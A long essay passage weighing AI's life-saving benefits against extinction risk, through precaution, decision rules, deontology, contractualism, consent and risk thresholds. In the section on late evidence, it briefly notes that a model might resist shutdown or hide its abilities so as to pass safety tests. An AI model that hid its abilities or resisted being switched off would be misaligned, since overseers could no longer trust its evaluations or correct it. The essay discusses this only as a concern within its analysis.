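A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may seem acceptable. But if it is acceptable once, it seems just as acceptable the next time. After 10,000 such gambles, the chance that at least one has ended in ruin is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

After 50,000 exposures, the cumulative chance of ruin is over 99%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. In Häggström's example, each new AI model carries a 2% risk, so the cumulative risk passes 50% after 35 releases.

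The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the risk never falls. Suppose the first release carries a 2% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before. The chance of surviving all of them, even if the releases never stop, is

0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × … ≈ 96%

If the first release carries a 2% risk of extinction and each later release carries half the risk of the one before, extinction never becomes likely, because the risks add up to only 4%. If the risk doubled with each release instead, extinction would be more likely than survival after five releases. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether safety research keeps up with the growing power of the models.

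Even when ruin is certain eventually, it may take a very long time to become likely. If the risk from each release is 2% divided by the number of the release (2% for the first, 1% for the second, 0.67% for the third), ruin is certain eventually, but its total probability after a million releases is only about 25%.

The 63% figure also depends on every gamble being independent. Suppose the 2% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a training method that all companies use produces AI that will turn against people. Then either the first release is fatal or every release is safe, so 35 releases carry the same 2% risk as one. Real releases probably fall between these extremes, since new models share methods with old ones but also have new abilities.

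Risk accumulates over repeated releases, which is a good reason to limit the total risk, but it doesn't show that the limit should be zero. If people were willing to accept a 1% total risk of collapse over 35 independent releases, each release could carry a risk of about 1 in 3,500.

### Can a loss be infinite?

Taleb and colleagues make another argument that would set the limit at zero. They measure harm by how much people lose and how long the loss lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so they count it as an infinite loss. Even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, so the number of lives AI could save would not matter.

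One problem with treating extinction as an infinite loss is that it makes all risks of extinction equally bad. A 1% chance and a 50% chance of an infinite loss both give an infinite expected loss, so by this measure a company that reduced the risk from 50% to 1% would have achieved nothing. People could avoid this result by always choosing the option with the lowest chance of extinction and using lives saved only to break ties. But then they would have to give up a cure for cancer to avoid even a negligible risk.

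Gains can be infinite too. The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees that global risks should be treated differently from individual ones, but a commenter on his blog suggested that the benefits of genetically modified crops might also be infinite, or at least very large. A cure that prevents one death a year forever has infinite value if duration counts in the same way. Taleb and colleagues could correctly reply that the cure makes each future year only slightly better, while extinction removes the year entirely. But comparing gains and losses year by year is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. By that analysis, if AI made every future year 1% better, it would be worth a one-time extinction risk of just under 1%.

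Another commenter objected more simply that each life has finite value and the universe will contain a finite number of lives, so ruin stops further gains but doesn't cause an infinite loss. Even when the worked example counts Bostrom's 10^16 future people, its break-even risk is 4 in a trillion, which is extremely strict but above zero.

Banning AI is also a gamble if other things could cause extinction. Suppose wars, pandemics and asteroids together carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, so that humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years. An AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone immediately, but if it doesn't, it halves the other risks for good. Humanity can then expect to last

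0.98 × 2,000 = 1,960 years

This resembles Aaronson's argument for accepting a 2% risk. It is less attractive to people alive today, because the lower yearly risk would take about 40 years to make up for the initial 2%.

Taleb and colleagues are suspicious of such bargains because, they argue, adding something new to counter a threat often creates new threats, and removing the source of the danger is usually wiser. Someone worried about engineered pandemics, for example, could restrict the laboratories that work with dangerous viruses instead of building a superintelligence to stop the next outbreak. This is a good reply when the safer measure would work about as well, which needs to be checked.

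### Evidence that comes too late

Safety rules usually improve after accidents, but after extinction nobody would be left to improve them. Taleb and colleagues compare relying on a clean record to surviving one round of Russian roulette and concluding that the game is safe. They also cite the 2008 financial crash. Economic data had been stable since the 1980s, while banks were becoming so dependent on one another that a failure could spread through the whole system.

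We can learn very little about small risks from a clean record. After 35 safe releases of equally dangerous AI models, we could rule out only a risk above about 8% per release (with 95% confidence). Showing that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 safe releases. Newer models are also more capable, so the record of older ones may not apply to them.

Taleb and colleagues argue that when ruin is possible, more uncertainty should lead to more caution, because it makes extreme outcomes more likely. So even if the surveys of AI experts are guesswork, that isn't a reason to feel safe.

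This is the strongest of their three arguments, and it supports asking developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. But some evidence can arrive in time, because researchers can test in a closed laboratory whether a model helps people make pathogens or resists being switched off. Häggström doubts that such tests are enough, because no finite number of them can cover every situation a model will face, and a clever enough model could hide its abilities. If so, passing a test is least reassuring for the most dangerous models, though failing one is still a useful warning.

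People who demand near-certainty also need to say what probability they mean. A developer who is 99.9% sure that a model is safe may sound nearly certain, but the remaining 0.1% risk means an expected loss of 8 million lives. Gelman is sceptical of phrases such as "burden of proof" and "scientific near-certainty" because they can make an argument one-sided. Replacing such a phrase with a figure turns the principle into an absolute limit, and its supporters then have to explain why the limit is not ten times higher or lower.

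The principle's main test case, genetically modified crops, now looks less convincing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, says that modified crops and nuclear power now look "badly out of date" as examples of dangers that call for such caution. Taleb and colleagues would answer that only a very long safe history counts as evidence. But a worldwide ban would prevent the crops from building that history, so the ban could last for generations even if they were harmless.

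### The people who die waiting

A commenter on Gelman's blog recalls that Jon Baron once called the precautionary principle an example of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing. If proving the cancer system safe took ten years, about 100 million people would die of cancer in the meantime, and a regulator who asked only whether the developer had proved the system safe would not consider those deaths.

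Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing", because every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A regulator who had to avoid all possible harm could neither approve the cancer system nor reject it. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their principle only to ruin. Cancer deaths don't spread from one patient to the next, so their principle allows a regulator to reject the system, but it gives the 100 million deaths no weight in that decision.

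They faced a similar objection, that modified crops could prevent famine, and compared it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy, and note that the United States was turning more than 40% of its corn into ethanol, enough to feed two thirds of a billion people. For vitamin A deficiency, they prefer adding vitamins to ordinary food over growing modified "golden rice".

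A similar argument works for much of AI, because driverless taxis and ECG alerts save lives without requiring superintelligence. The argument is much weaker for diseases that no existing tool or ordinary research is likely to cure soon. A safer alternative also helps only if people use it. For example, better farm policy can't help hungry children until a government adopts it.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working can't be recovered. The death of a patient during a pause in AI development is irreversible too, so irreversibility alone doesn't distinguish it from extinction. Extinction differs in that it leaves nobody to change course, as survivors could after a mistaken pause. That is a reason to take much more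 care to avoid extinction, though the patients' deaths should still count.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle for situations in which nobody knows the probabilities. It uses the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes an example in which one option leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the other to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second option if they had no idea of the odds.

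Maximin is too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option worth 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another worth 15 or 5. Someone using maximin would give up the chance of 15 to avoid getting 5 instead of 6. Gardiner therefore applies the rule only under four conditions, partly taken from the philosopher John Rawls.

| Gardiner's condition | Does advanced AI meet it? |
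|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Largely, since estimates range from 0.38% to about 50% |
| The rejected option could have an unacceptable outcome | Yes, extinction |
| The threat is realistic | Yes, judging by the expert surveys |
| People care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees | Perhaps for wealth, but not for health |

The last condition is the difficult one. In Jones's model with γ at 3, even unlimited wealth makes life only about 8% better, so people might give it up without much regret. They would regret giving up a cure for cancer more. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

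One defense of the condition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Aldred, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. This would justify giving up the cure, but it assumes an answer to the question the principle was supposed to settle, which is whether any gain can make up for a risk of extinction.

Maximin also supports caution only if the cautious option has a better worst case. If a pandemic or an asteroid could wipe out humanity without AI, the worst case is extinction either way, and the rule doesn't favour either option. Similarly, for a patient with terminal cancer who thinks only of their own survival, the worst case is an early death with or without AI.

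The principle works best for precautions with only minor drawbacks, such as keeping a new model off the internet while researchers test it. Sunstein warns that the principle may be trivial in such cases, since almost everyone would pay a dollar to avoid a possible catastrophe.

### Counting what people give up

Unlike maximin, the minimax regret rule takes lost benefits into account. Regret is the difference between what people get and the most they could have got in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With Bostrom's figures of 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, this rule can lead to a very different choice from maximin.

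| Choice | Years left if the AI is safe | Years left if it would kill everyone | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch it | 1,400 | 0 | 0 years | 40 years |
| Never launch it | 40 | 40 | 40 years | 1,360 years |

Someone using maximin would never launch the AI, while someone using minimax regret would. If the AI gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the largest regret from never launching would fall to 20 years, and neither person would launch it. With these figures, someone using minimax regret would launch the AI whenever it would more than double the years people have left.

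Neither minimax regret nor maximin takes probabilities into account. With Bostrom's figures, a person who always followed minimax regret would launch at a 99% risk of extinction, and a person who always followed maximin would refuse at a risk of one in a billion. Both choices are absurd when the risk is even roughly known.

### When people know only a range

Some economists deny that anyone is ever completely ignorant of the odds. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every possible event, because their choices reveal what they expect. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from his Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that wouldn't mean the dogs knew the real risks.

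Sunstein agrees, however, that complete ignorance is rare. More often people know a range, which can be enough to decide. The cancer system's break-even risk is 1 in 800 a year, or 0.125%. If experts could agree only that the risk was between 0.2% and 5%, the expected loss would exceed the benefit throughout that range. If they put it between 0.001% and 0.1%, the benefit would always be larger. A range from 0.01% to 1% would leave the question open.

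For such cases, Sunstein considers a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which would support elaborate steps against horrific risks even when nobody can say how likely they are. He would first ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people lose by avoiding it. A society that spent everything on preventing one possible catastrophe might have nothing left to prevent a less severe danger that had a 90% chance of happening.

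He also wants regulators to consider the best cases, which may include "miracles". Rowell (2020), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, points out that policymakers have a growing literature on managing catastrophes but none on managing extremely good outcomes such as curing cancer.

Extinction is clearly bad enough for Sunstein's principle to apply, so the answer depends on what we would lose by taking each precaution. If superintelligence could end most cancer deaths, a permanent ban might lead to almost 10 million more deaths a year until medicine found another way to prevent them. A five-year pause might lead to up to 50 million. Extinction would kill 160 times as many people, which is a reason to pause, but whether the pause is justified also depends on how much it would lower the risk. If it lowered the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8 million expected lives and lose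 up to 50 million.

Sunstein ends by supporting strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those AI might cause, when it would be imprudent to wait for more information. If we take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That is much harder to accept if an unnecessary pause causes 50 million deaths than if an unnecessary precaution wastes money. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, strict testing of the most powerful models, with existing medical AI still in use, would cause far fewer deaths than a pause.

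## Can saving lives justify endangering people who have not agreed?

A pause in AI development would let some patients die, and a launch might kill everyone. The calculations so far treat these deaths as interchangeable, which many people think is a mistake. For example, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy person and transplanting the organs. Almost everyone thinks that would be wrong, even though four more people would live.

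The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* contrasts this with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think diverting it is acceptable. One explanation is that the surgeon uses the healthy person's body to save the others, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five workers even if the other track were empty.

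A company that launches a dangerous AI is more like the person who diverts the trolley. Its cures would work just as well if nobody else were in danger, so a right not to be used as a means does little to protect the eight billion people it endangers. They need a right not to be endangered. Many philosophers accept such a right, according to *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024), but they have trouble explaining what it forbids, since driving to work also endangers people who haven't agreed to the risk.

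Smith suggests that we can understand risk either as the probability of a harm or in terms of how normal the harm would be. A careful driver hits a pedestrian only if something abnormal happens, such as a brake failure. This may explain why careful driving violates nobody's rights, but it doesn't settle much about AI. People who expect advanced AI to seek power would call a takeover the normal result of building it, while people who see AI as a controllable tool would call it an abnormal malfunction.

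### A duty that gives way when enough is at stake

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but few people would follow it if the world really were about to perish.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a more moderate view called threshold deontology. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, explains that under this view a person may not kill an innocent bystander to save two or three others, but if enough lives are at stake, the killing becomes permissible or even a duty. The philosopher Anthony Ellis imagined terrorists who will blow up a plane unless somebody murders an innocent person. A threshold deontologist would refuse to kill if the plane had one passenger but might agree if it had 400.

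Kagan and others have distinguished several versions of the view. The simplest gives every duty the same threshold. In a more plausible version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so stepping on a snail takes much less to justify than stepping on a baby.

Neither version would let a company do something certain to cause extinction for the sake of people now alive, because none of them would be left to benefit. Threshold deontology can permit dangerous AI only because extinction is a risk rather than a certainty, so it needs a rule about risks as well as a threshold number of lives.

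### Why a thousand lives and not nine hundred?

Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If 1,000 lives can justify torturing an innocent person, it is hard to see why 900 can't.

Alexander also shows that a precise threshold leads to strange results. Suppose the police may torture a terrorist's innocent mother only if at least 100 lives are at stake. Her son has hidden 100 hostages beside bombs. The police begin torturing her, and he reveals where just one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, so the police must stop and let them die. In another of his cases, there are 99 hostages from the start, and the police lure a man in a wheelchair towards the bomb to reach the threshold.

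AI developers could face a similar temptation. Suppose a risky system were acceptable only if it would save a million lives. A company whose system would save 990,000 would then benefit if a rival's safer treatment failed, because that would leave another 10,000 people for its system to save.

In a thesis on threshold deontology, Cook replies that a threshold is a range. Killing one person might be wrong if it saves fewer than 50 people, optional if it saves between 50 and 100, and a duty if it saves more. This fits how people's judgements become uncertain before they change. Cook would find the ends of the range by averaging a community's considered judgements, and accepts that different cultures may have different ranges. Ellis had already rejected this kind of answer. He thought that if everyone agreed on 50 but nobody could say why, the agreement would be a "bizarre mystery" and no guide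 to morality.

Cook's answer works better for a hostage crisis than for AI. A country can follow its own values when the people in danger are its own citizens, but an AI that could kill everyone also endangers people whose cultures set stricter limits.

Moore gives a different reply in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018). He thinks the more stringent obligation always takes priority, which is the duty not to kill below the threshold and the duty to prevent a disaster above it. If so, the threshold is the point where the second duty becomes more stringent, rather than an exception deontologists added to escape awkward examples. This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds don't belong in the theory, but it doesn't establish where they should be. People do manage with inexact boundaries elsewhere, though. They know that 150 miles an hour is too fast on a wet road, even though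 nobody can say exactly what speed is the limit.

### Is failing to save people as bad as endangering them?

Andreessen calls preventing AI that would have saved someone a form of murder. Most deontologists would disagree, because they think killing is worse than letting someone die. On their view, a company that never builds a cancer cure does less wrong than one that causes as many deaths as the cure would have prevented. Some libertarians deny that anyone has a right to be helped. Critics reply that failing to prevent a death is just as blameworthy as causing one if preventing it would have been easy.

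Someone who accepts the distinction between harming people and failing to help them should be careful about applying it to a ban. A government that doesn't pay for a cure fails to help, but one that seizes a finished cure interferes with somebody else's rescue, which is closer to taking away a patient's ventilator. But it also matters whether the rescue endangers other people. If police stop an ambulance from racing through a crowded market, they haven't murdered the patient inside, even if he dies.

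The permission not to help may have a threshold too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that people may put their own projects first only until the consequences of doing so become awful enough. A company that could safely end cancer but chose to make video games instead would probably be past that threshold.

Threshold deontology can also produce a break-even risk. The encyclopedia notes that the version with a rising threshold may always give the same answers as a calculation that counts harm the agent causes more heavily. Someone who would kill one person to save 400, but not to save 40, treats a death they cause as at least 40 times as bad as one they allow, and at most 400 times. The system that saves 40,000 lives a year then breaks even at an annual extinction risk between 1 in 8 million and 1 in 80 million, instead of 5 in a million.

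Those weights come from a case of deliberate murder, and an AI company doesn't intend to kill anyone. Someone who would divert the trolley to save five workers uses a weight of 5 at most. With that weight, the system would break even at a risk of 1 in a million. But diverting the trolley only redirects an existing danger, while launching an AI creates a new one, so a weight somewhat above 5 seems reasonable. Even a weight of 40 would allow the system that prevents 10 million cancer deaths a year to carry an annual risk of 1 in 32,000.

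### When permitted risks add up

Risk is a harder problem for absolutists, who think a duty never gives way. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three rules they could follow. The first forbids any risk of breaking the duty, which rules out almost every action. The second applies the duty only when they are certain that an act would break it, which is almost never. The remaining rule sets a limit, such as a 10% chance of breaking the duty, below which good enough consequences can justify the act.

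Huemer illustrates the difficulty with criminal punishment. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person could never convict anyone without absolute certainty. But a court system that accepts even a small chance of error in each case will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found a problem with limits. In their example, which Tarsney retells, two skiers on different slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Shooting a murderer is allowed, but shooting someone who has no idea of the danger is forbidden. Say the limit is 10%, and each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

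1 − 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 17%

so it seems you may not shoot both.

Tarsney's solution is to judge each choice separately, even if a single bullet would hit both skiers. The drawback, which he admits, is that you may shoot both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them one at a time. If the only possible shot would hit both, there is just one choice to judge, and its 17% risk is over the limit.

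Another solution is to ask what each skier could object to. Each faces at most a 9% chance of being killed while innocent, and shooting one doesn't give the other a stronger complaint. That seems right for the skiers, but it doesn't help AI companies, because their models all endanger the same people. Each launch adds to everyone's risk of death, even if that launch alone is within the limit. Anyone who bases the limit on individual rights should therefore apply it to the total risk a person faces from AI, which no single company controls.

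Tarsney also tries to show that a limit need not be arbitrary. He argues from a general principle of rational choice that, in simple cases, an act is permissible only if the chance that it breaks a duty is below 50%. That is only a minimum requirement, and he concedes that it looks far too lax for serious wrongs. A judge shouldn't punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and an AI company certainly shouldn't take a 49% risk of killing everyone.

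His strongest argument is against absolutism itself. It seems permissible to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person if that is certain to save ten others. If a thousand people may each do this once, it seems that one person may do it a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a button. The button would save 10,000 people but kill about ten, with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of killing nobody. If pressing it is acceptable, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to kill exactly ten people for certain to save the same 10,000. An absolutist has to reject at least one of these steps, and rejecting any of them looks awkward.

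### When many small claims outweigh a large one

Deontologists also disagree about whether harms to different people can be added together. Nobody experiences the sum of a million headaches, so it seems wrong to let someone die to prevent them. But if harms could never be added, there would be no reason to save five people instead of one.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, argues for a compromise called limited aggregation, in which we add up only claims that are strong enough to be relevant. Saving many people from being permanently bedridden can matter more than saving one person's life, but preventing a very minor harm can't, however many people would suffer it. Mann (2026) explains that the test for relevance compares claims in pairs. A headache is too minor compared with an early death to count against it at all.

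On this view, saving 50 million chatbot users ten minutes a year each could never justify 50 deaths. The view is harder to apply when there are deaths on both sides and those on one side are unlikely. A *Summary* of the philosopher Emma Curran's work on catastrophic risk explains one method, which scales the strength of each person's claim by the probability of the harm. Someone with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death then has a very weak claim. *On Limited Aggregation* reports that Michael Otsuka would not add up many people's low risks of death against one person's certainty of serious harm. He relies on Frances Kamm's principle that some gains and losses are too small to count when someone else has much more at stake.

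The table applies this method to an AI that would save 40,000 lives in a year and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, which is an expected loss of 80,000 lives. The table assumes that a claim is irrelevant if it is less than a thousandth as strong as the competing claim.

| Who would be saved | Claim of each person the AI might save | Claim of each person it endangers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
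| 40,000 patients whose names we know | Almost certain death without it | 1 in 100,000 chance of death | Launch |
| 40,000 people out of 8 billion, and nobody knows who | 5 in a million chance of death without it | 1 in 100,000 chance of death | Don't launch |

The number of lives is the same in both rows, so the answer depends only on whether we have a list of names. With a list, saving even one patient would justify the launch. Francis objects that this method gives far too much priority to people we can identify, and argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk that many people will die rather than save a few from certain death. That is surely right about extinction, because if the AI did kill everyone, each of the eight billion people would lose as much as the patient would lose by dying.

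Limited aggregation has other problems. If ten million people each drive to a shop for headache pills, with a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal crash, each trip seems reasonable. But on average one person dies so that the others can get rid of their headaches, which looks like the exchange the view was supposed to forbid. The philosopher Joe Horton has argued that the view also faces a "fatal dilemma". *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* replies that one half of the dilemma is avoidable. It accepts the other half as unavoidable but not devastating: merging two choices can reverse both results, so that two groups who would each lose separately win together. A health ministry might still find it awkward if the right decision for two hospitals together were the opposite of the right decision for each.

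### Can the risk be justified to each person?

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably object to a policy. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so the total gain isn't enough to justify a policy to the people who lose from it. Their objections depend on whether we consider the risks they faced beforehand or what actually happened to them.

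Suppose a disease will kill 1 in 1,000 people, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 1 in 100,000. Vaccinating a country of one million will save about 1,000 people and kill about ten. Beforehand, everyone has a reason to accept the vaccine, because it cuts their chance of dying by 99%. The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging social risks this way.

By this standard, the system that saves 40,000 lives a year would be acceptable at an extinction risk of 1 in a million, if everyone had an equal chance of benefiting. Each person's yearly risk of death would fall by 5 in a million and rise by 1 in a million.

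Frick limits this reasoning by requiring that every step be justifiable to each person when someone takes it. Without this requirement, the reasoning could justify a lottery that chooses a few people for deadly medical experiments, because the lottery would improve everyone's chances of survival if the experiments saved enough lives. Under the requirement, researchers can't justify the experiment to the person whose name was drawn, since by then it only harms her.

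Frick's test would also apply to a hospital AI after its launch. Suppose a diagnostic model lowers every patient's risk on average, but doctors later discover it gives dangerous advice to people with a rare blood disorder. Those patients could reasonably object if the hospital kept using it on them. If a launch led to extinction, people might never have the chance to make that objection, because the company could make its last decision before anyone knew the launch had gone wrong.

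The bigger difficulty is that people rarely benefit equally. If the system served only 800 million people, each one's annual risk of death from the causes it addresses would fall by 50 in a million, and the other 7.2 billion would share the danger without benefiting. At an annual extinction risk of 20 in a million, the system would cause 160,000 expected deaths a year to save 40,000 lives. Yet a contractualist who compares individuals might have to approve it, because each person served would lose a net reduction of 30 in a million if the launch were stopped, and each of the others faces an increase of only 20 in a million if it goes ahead. The strongest individual complaint is therefore against stopping the launch. Frick doesn't think contractualism is the whole of morality, so he can cite the total expected deaths as a separate reason to refuse. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse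 than failing to prevent it could also give more weight to the complaints of the 7.2 billion.

Judging by outcomes avoids the dependence on names and odds, but it can forbid too much. Planes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground. No passenger's convenience matters as much as one of those deaths, so if the victims' complaints count in full, it seems that nobody should fly. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* finds such conclusions implausible, but also objects that judging beforehand makes irrelevant facts about identity important. It proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

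Life-saving AI is a little easier to defend than flying, because a patient who dies without it loses as much as a person who dies because of it. Since their complaints are equally strong, most people would choose the option in which fewer people die. This argument doesn't apply to a system that only makes work more convenient.

### The same gamble at 20 and at 80

A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year. Suppose the figure for an 80-year-old is 6%. The table shows how each person's risk changes if an AI halves ordinary death rates but has a 0.1% chance per year of killing everyone.

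| | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death without the AI | 0.07% | 6% |
| Yearly risk of death with the AI | 0.135% | 3.1% |
| Extinction risk at which the AI makes no difference to their survival that year | 0.035% | 3% |

The AI nearly doubles the younger person's risk and nearly halves the older person's. An 80-year-old could sensibly accept a risk about 86 times as high as the younger person could.

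Looking at a single year exaggerates the conflict, because the 20-year-old will probably be 80 one day. Suppose the only danger is at launch, and permanently halving death rates would give the 20-year-old 67 more years instead of 60, and the 80-year-old 13 instead of 9. Launching then increases the younger person's life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below about 10%, and the older person's if it is below about 31%.

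The interests of the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old differ more when the launch can be delayed. If the launch has a 10% risk today and would have a 5% risk in ten years, waiting raises the 20-year-old's chance of living to see it succeed from 90% to 94%. It lowers the 80-year-old's chance from 90% to 51%, even if their yearly risk of death stays at 6% as they age. The 80-year-old is much more likely to die during the wait than from a failed launch today.

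### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom, whose timing model averages over everyone alive, recognises this conflict. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for better odds. Many philosophers and economists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom concludes that if they are right, the best launch date is probably earlier than in his main calculations.

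Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait because they have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and the poorer countries' younger populations only partly offset this gap.

His conclusion also depends on what makes a person badly off.

| Who counts as badly off | Effect on the best launch date |
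|---|---|
| People with few years left | Earlier |
| People who have lived few years so far | Later |
| People whose whole lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| People who may die before about 70 | Significantly later |

Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived less time.

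The last view threatens Bostrom's argument more. If about 70 years make a full life, the old have already had one, and a failed launch would deprive the young of theirs. Bostrom thinks this idea appeals mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

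The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but a child may still have a special complaint about losing the chance to grow up. An 80-year-old who dies in a failed launch loses a few years, while a 10-year-old loses nearly everything the 80-year-old has already had.

The argument about the poor is weaker still, because it assumes that they would get the treatments too. Even if they did, giving priority to the worst off can favour caution, because a poor 20-year-old who died in a failed launch would have had a short, hard life and so would be among the worst off.

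### Who has agreed?

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a risky operation, which is a problem for Bostrom's comparison with surgery. Häggström writes that it seems immoral at first glance for the head of an AI company to risk Häggström's life without asking him. He then explains why the medical rule is hard to extend to large engineering projects. Giving everyone a veto would stop all such projects, but the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out that anything less "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so Hansson would not call it informed consent. Häggström thinks the closest comparison may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which would also affect almost everyone.

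The patients who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either. If everyone could veto both the launch and the delay, nothing would be permissible. Consent can't be an absolute requirement when every option puts somebody's life at risk, although creating a danger still differs from leaving people with the dangers they already face.

Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent. He argues that AI companies need it even if their plans succeed, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. In his view, real consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. When he wrote in August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

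This is a reasonable compromise between giving everyone a veto and letting a few company heads decide. It also gives patients a vote, unlike a rule that considered only the people in danger. But an election in the United States would represent only about 4% of the world's people, and children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't vote.

A majority also can't always consent for a minority. Five patients who outvote a healthy person still have no right to his organs. Extinction is different because the people who vote for the risk would share it equally. The benefits are less likely to be shared equally, so voters in a rich country might approve a gamble that is good for them and bad for most of humanity. A treaty that guaranteed the resulting treatments to everyone would weaken that objection, since each country could then decide whether the offer was worth the danger.

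Consent is much easier to get for the AI that already saves lives. A patient can refuse a doctor's advice after an ECG alert, and nobody has to ride in a driverless taxi. Pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the road with driverless taxis, but a city can withdraw the taxis' permit.

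## What limits have been proposed, and who sets them?

Regulators have set limits on deadly risks for decades, mainly for nuclear plants, aircraft and dangerous cargo. For advanced AI, the European Union leaves developers to choose a limit, and OpenAI, one of the largest, does not state a number. The proposed figures come from individuals or other industries, and they are hard to compare because they measure different things.

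### Aaronson's 2%

In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, Aaronson proposed a 2% "Faust parameter", the highest chance of existential catastrophe he might accept so that humanity could learn the answers to all its greatest questions. The figure covers only risk taken for knowledge, so it is narrower than a limit on AI, and we can't infer from it how much risk he would accept to save lives.

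Some readers mistook the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never said that, but then also gave a figure of about 2% for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

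A commenter on the first post thought nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30%, and so found Aaronson's position inconsistent. Even if the two agreed on a limit of 2%, they could still disagree about whether to stop, because applying a limit requires an estimate of the risk.

### Two lines, and a duty in between

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how other industries set limits on risk, and many use two. In the British nuclear industry, a risk to a member of the public is "unacceptable" if it exceeds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per plant per year, and "broadly acceptable" if it is below 1 in a million. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In practice, this means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

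Suppose a plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 yearly risk of death. A new valve would halve the risk and prevent 0.3 expected deaths over 30 years, a benefit worth $3 million at the usual American figure of $10 million per death. If the valve cost $4 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator would probably have to install it anyway, because $4 million isn't grossly more than $3 million. If the valve cost $100 million, the operator could refuse.

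Critics say that ALARP is vague, makes people too cautious and stifles innovation. But it adds a requirement that Jones's calculations lack, which is that even a risk below the upper limit must be reduced further if a cheap measure can do so.

The rule is harder to defend when safety measures also lead to deaths. Suppose a delay for extra testing would prevent 40,000 expected deaths from an AI catastrophe, but 60,000 patients would die waiting. Since 60,000 isn't grossly more than 40,000, the rule would seem to require the delay, even though more people would be expected to die with it. That is justified only if a death in the catastrophe counts at least one and a half times as much as an individual patient's death.

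### The same limits applied to AI

The British nuclear limits, like Buffon's cutoff, concern one person's chance of dying. Regulators often set separate "societal" limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

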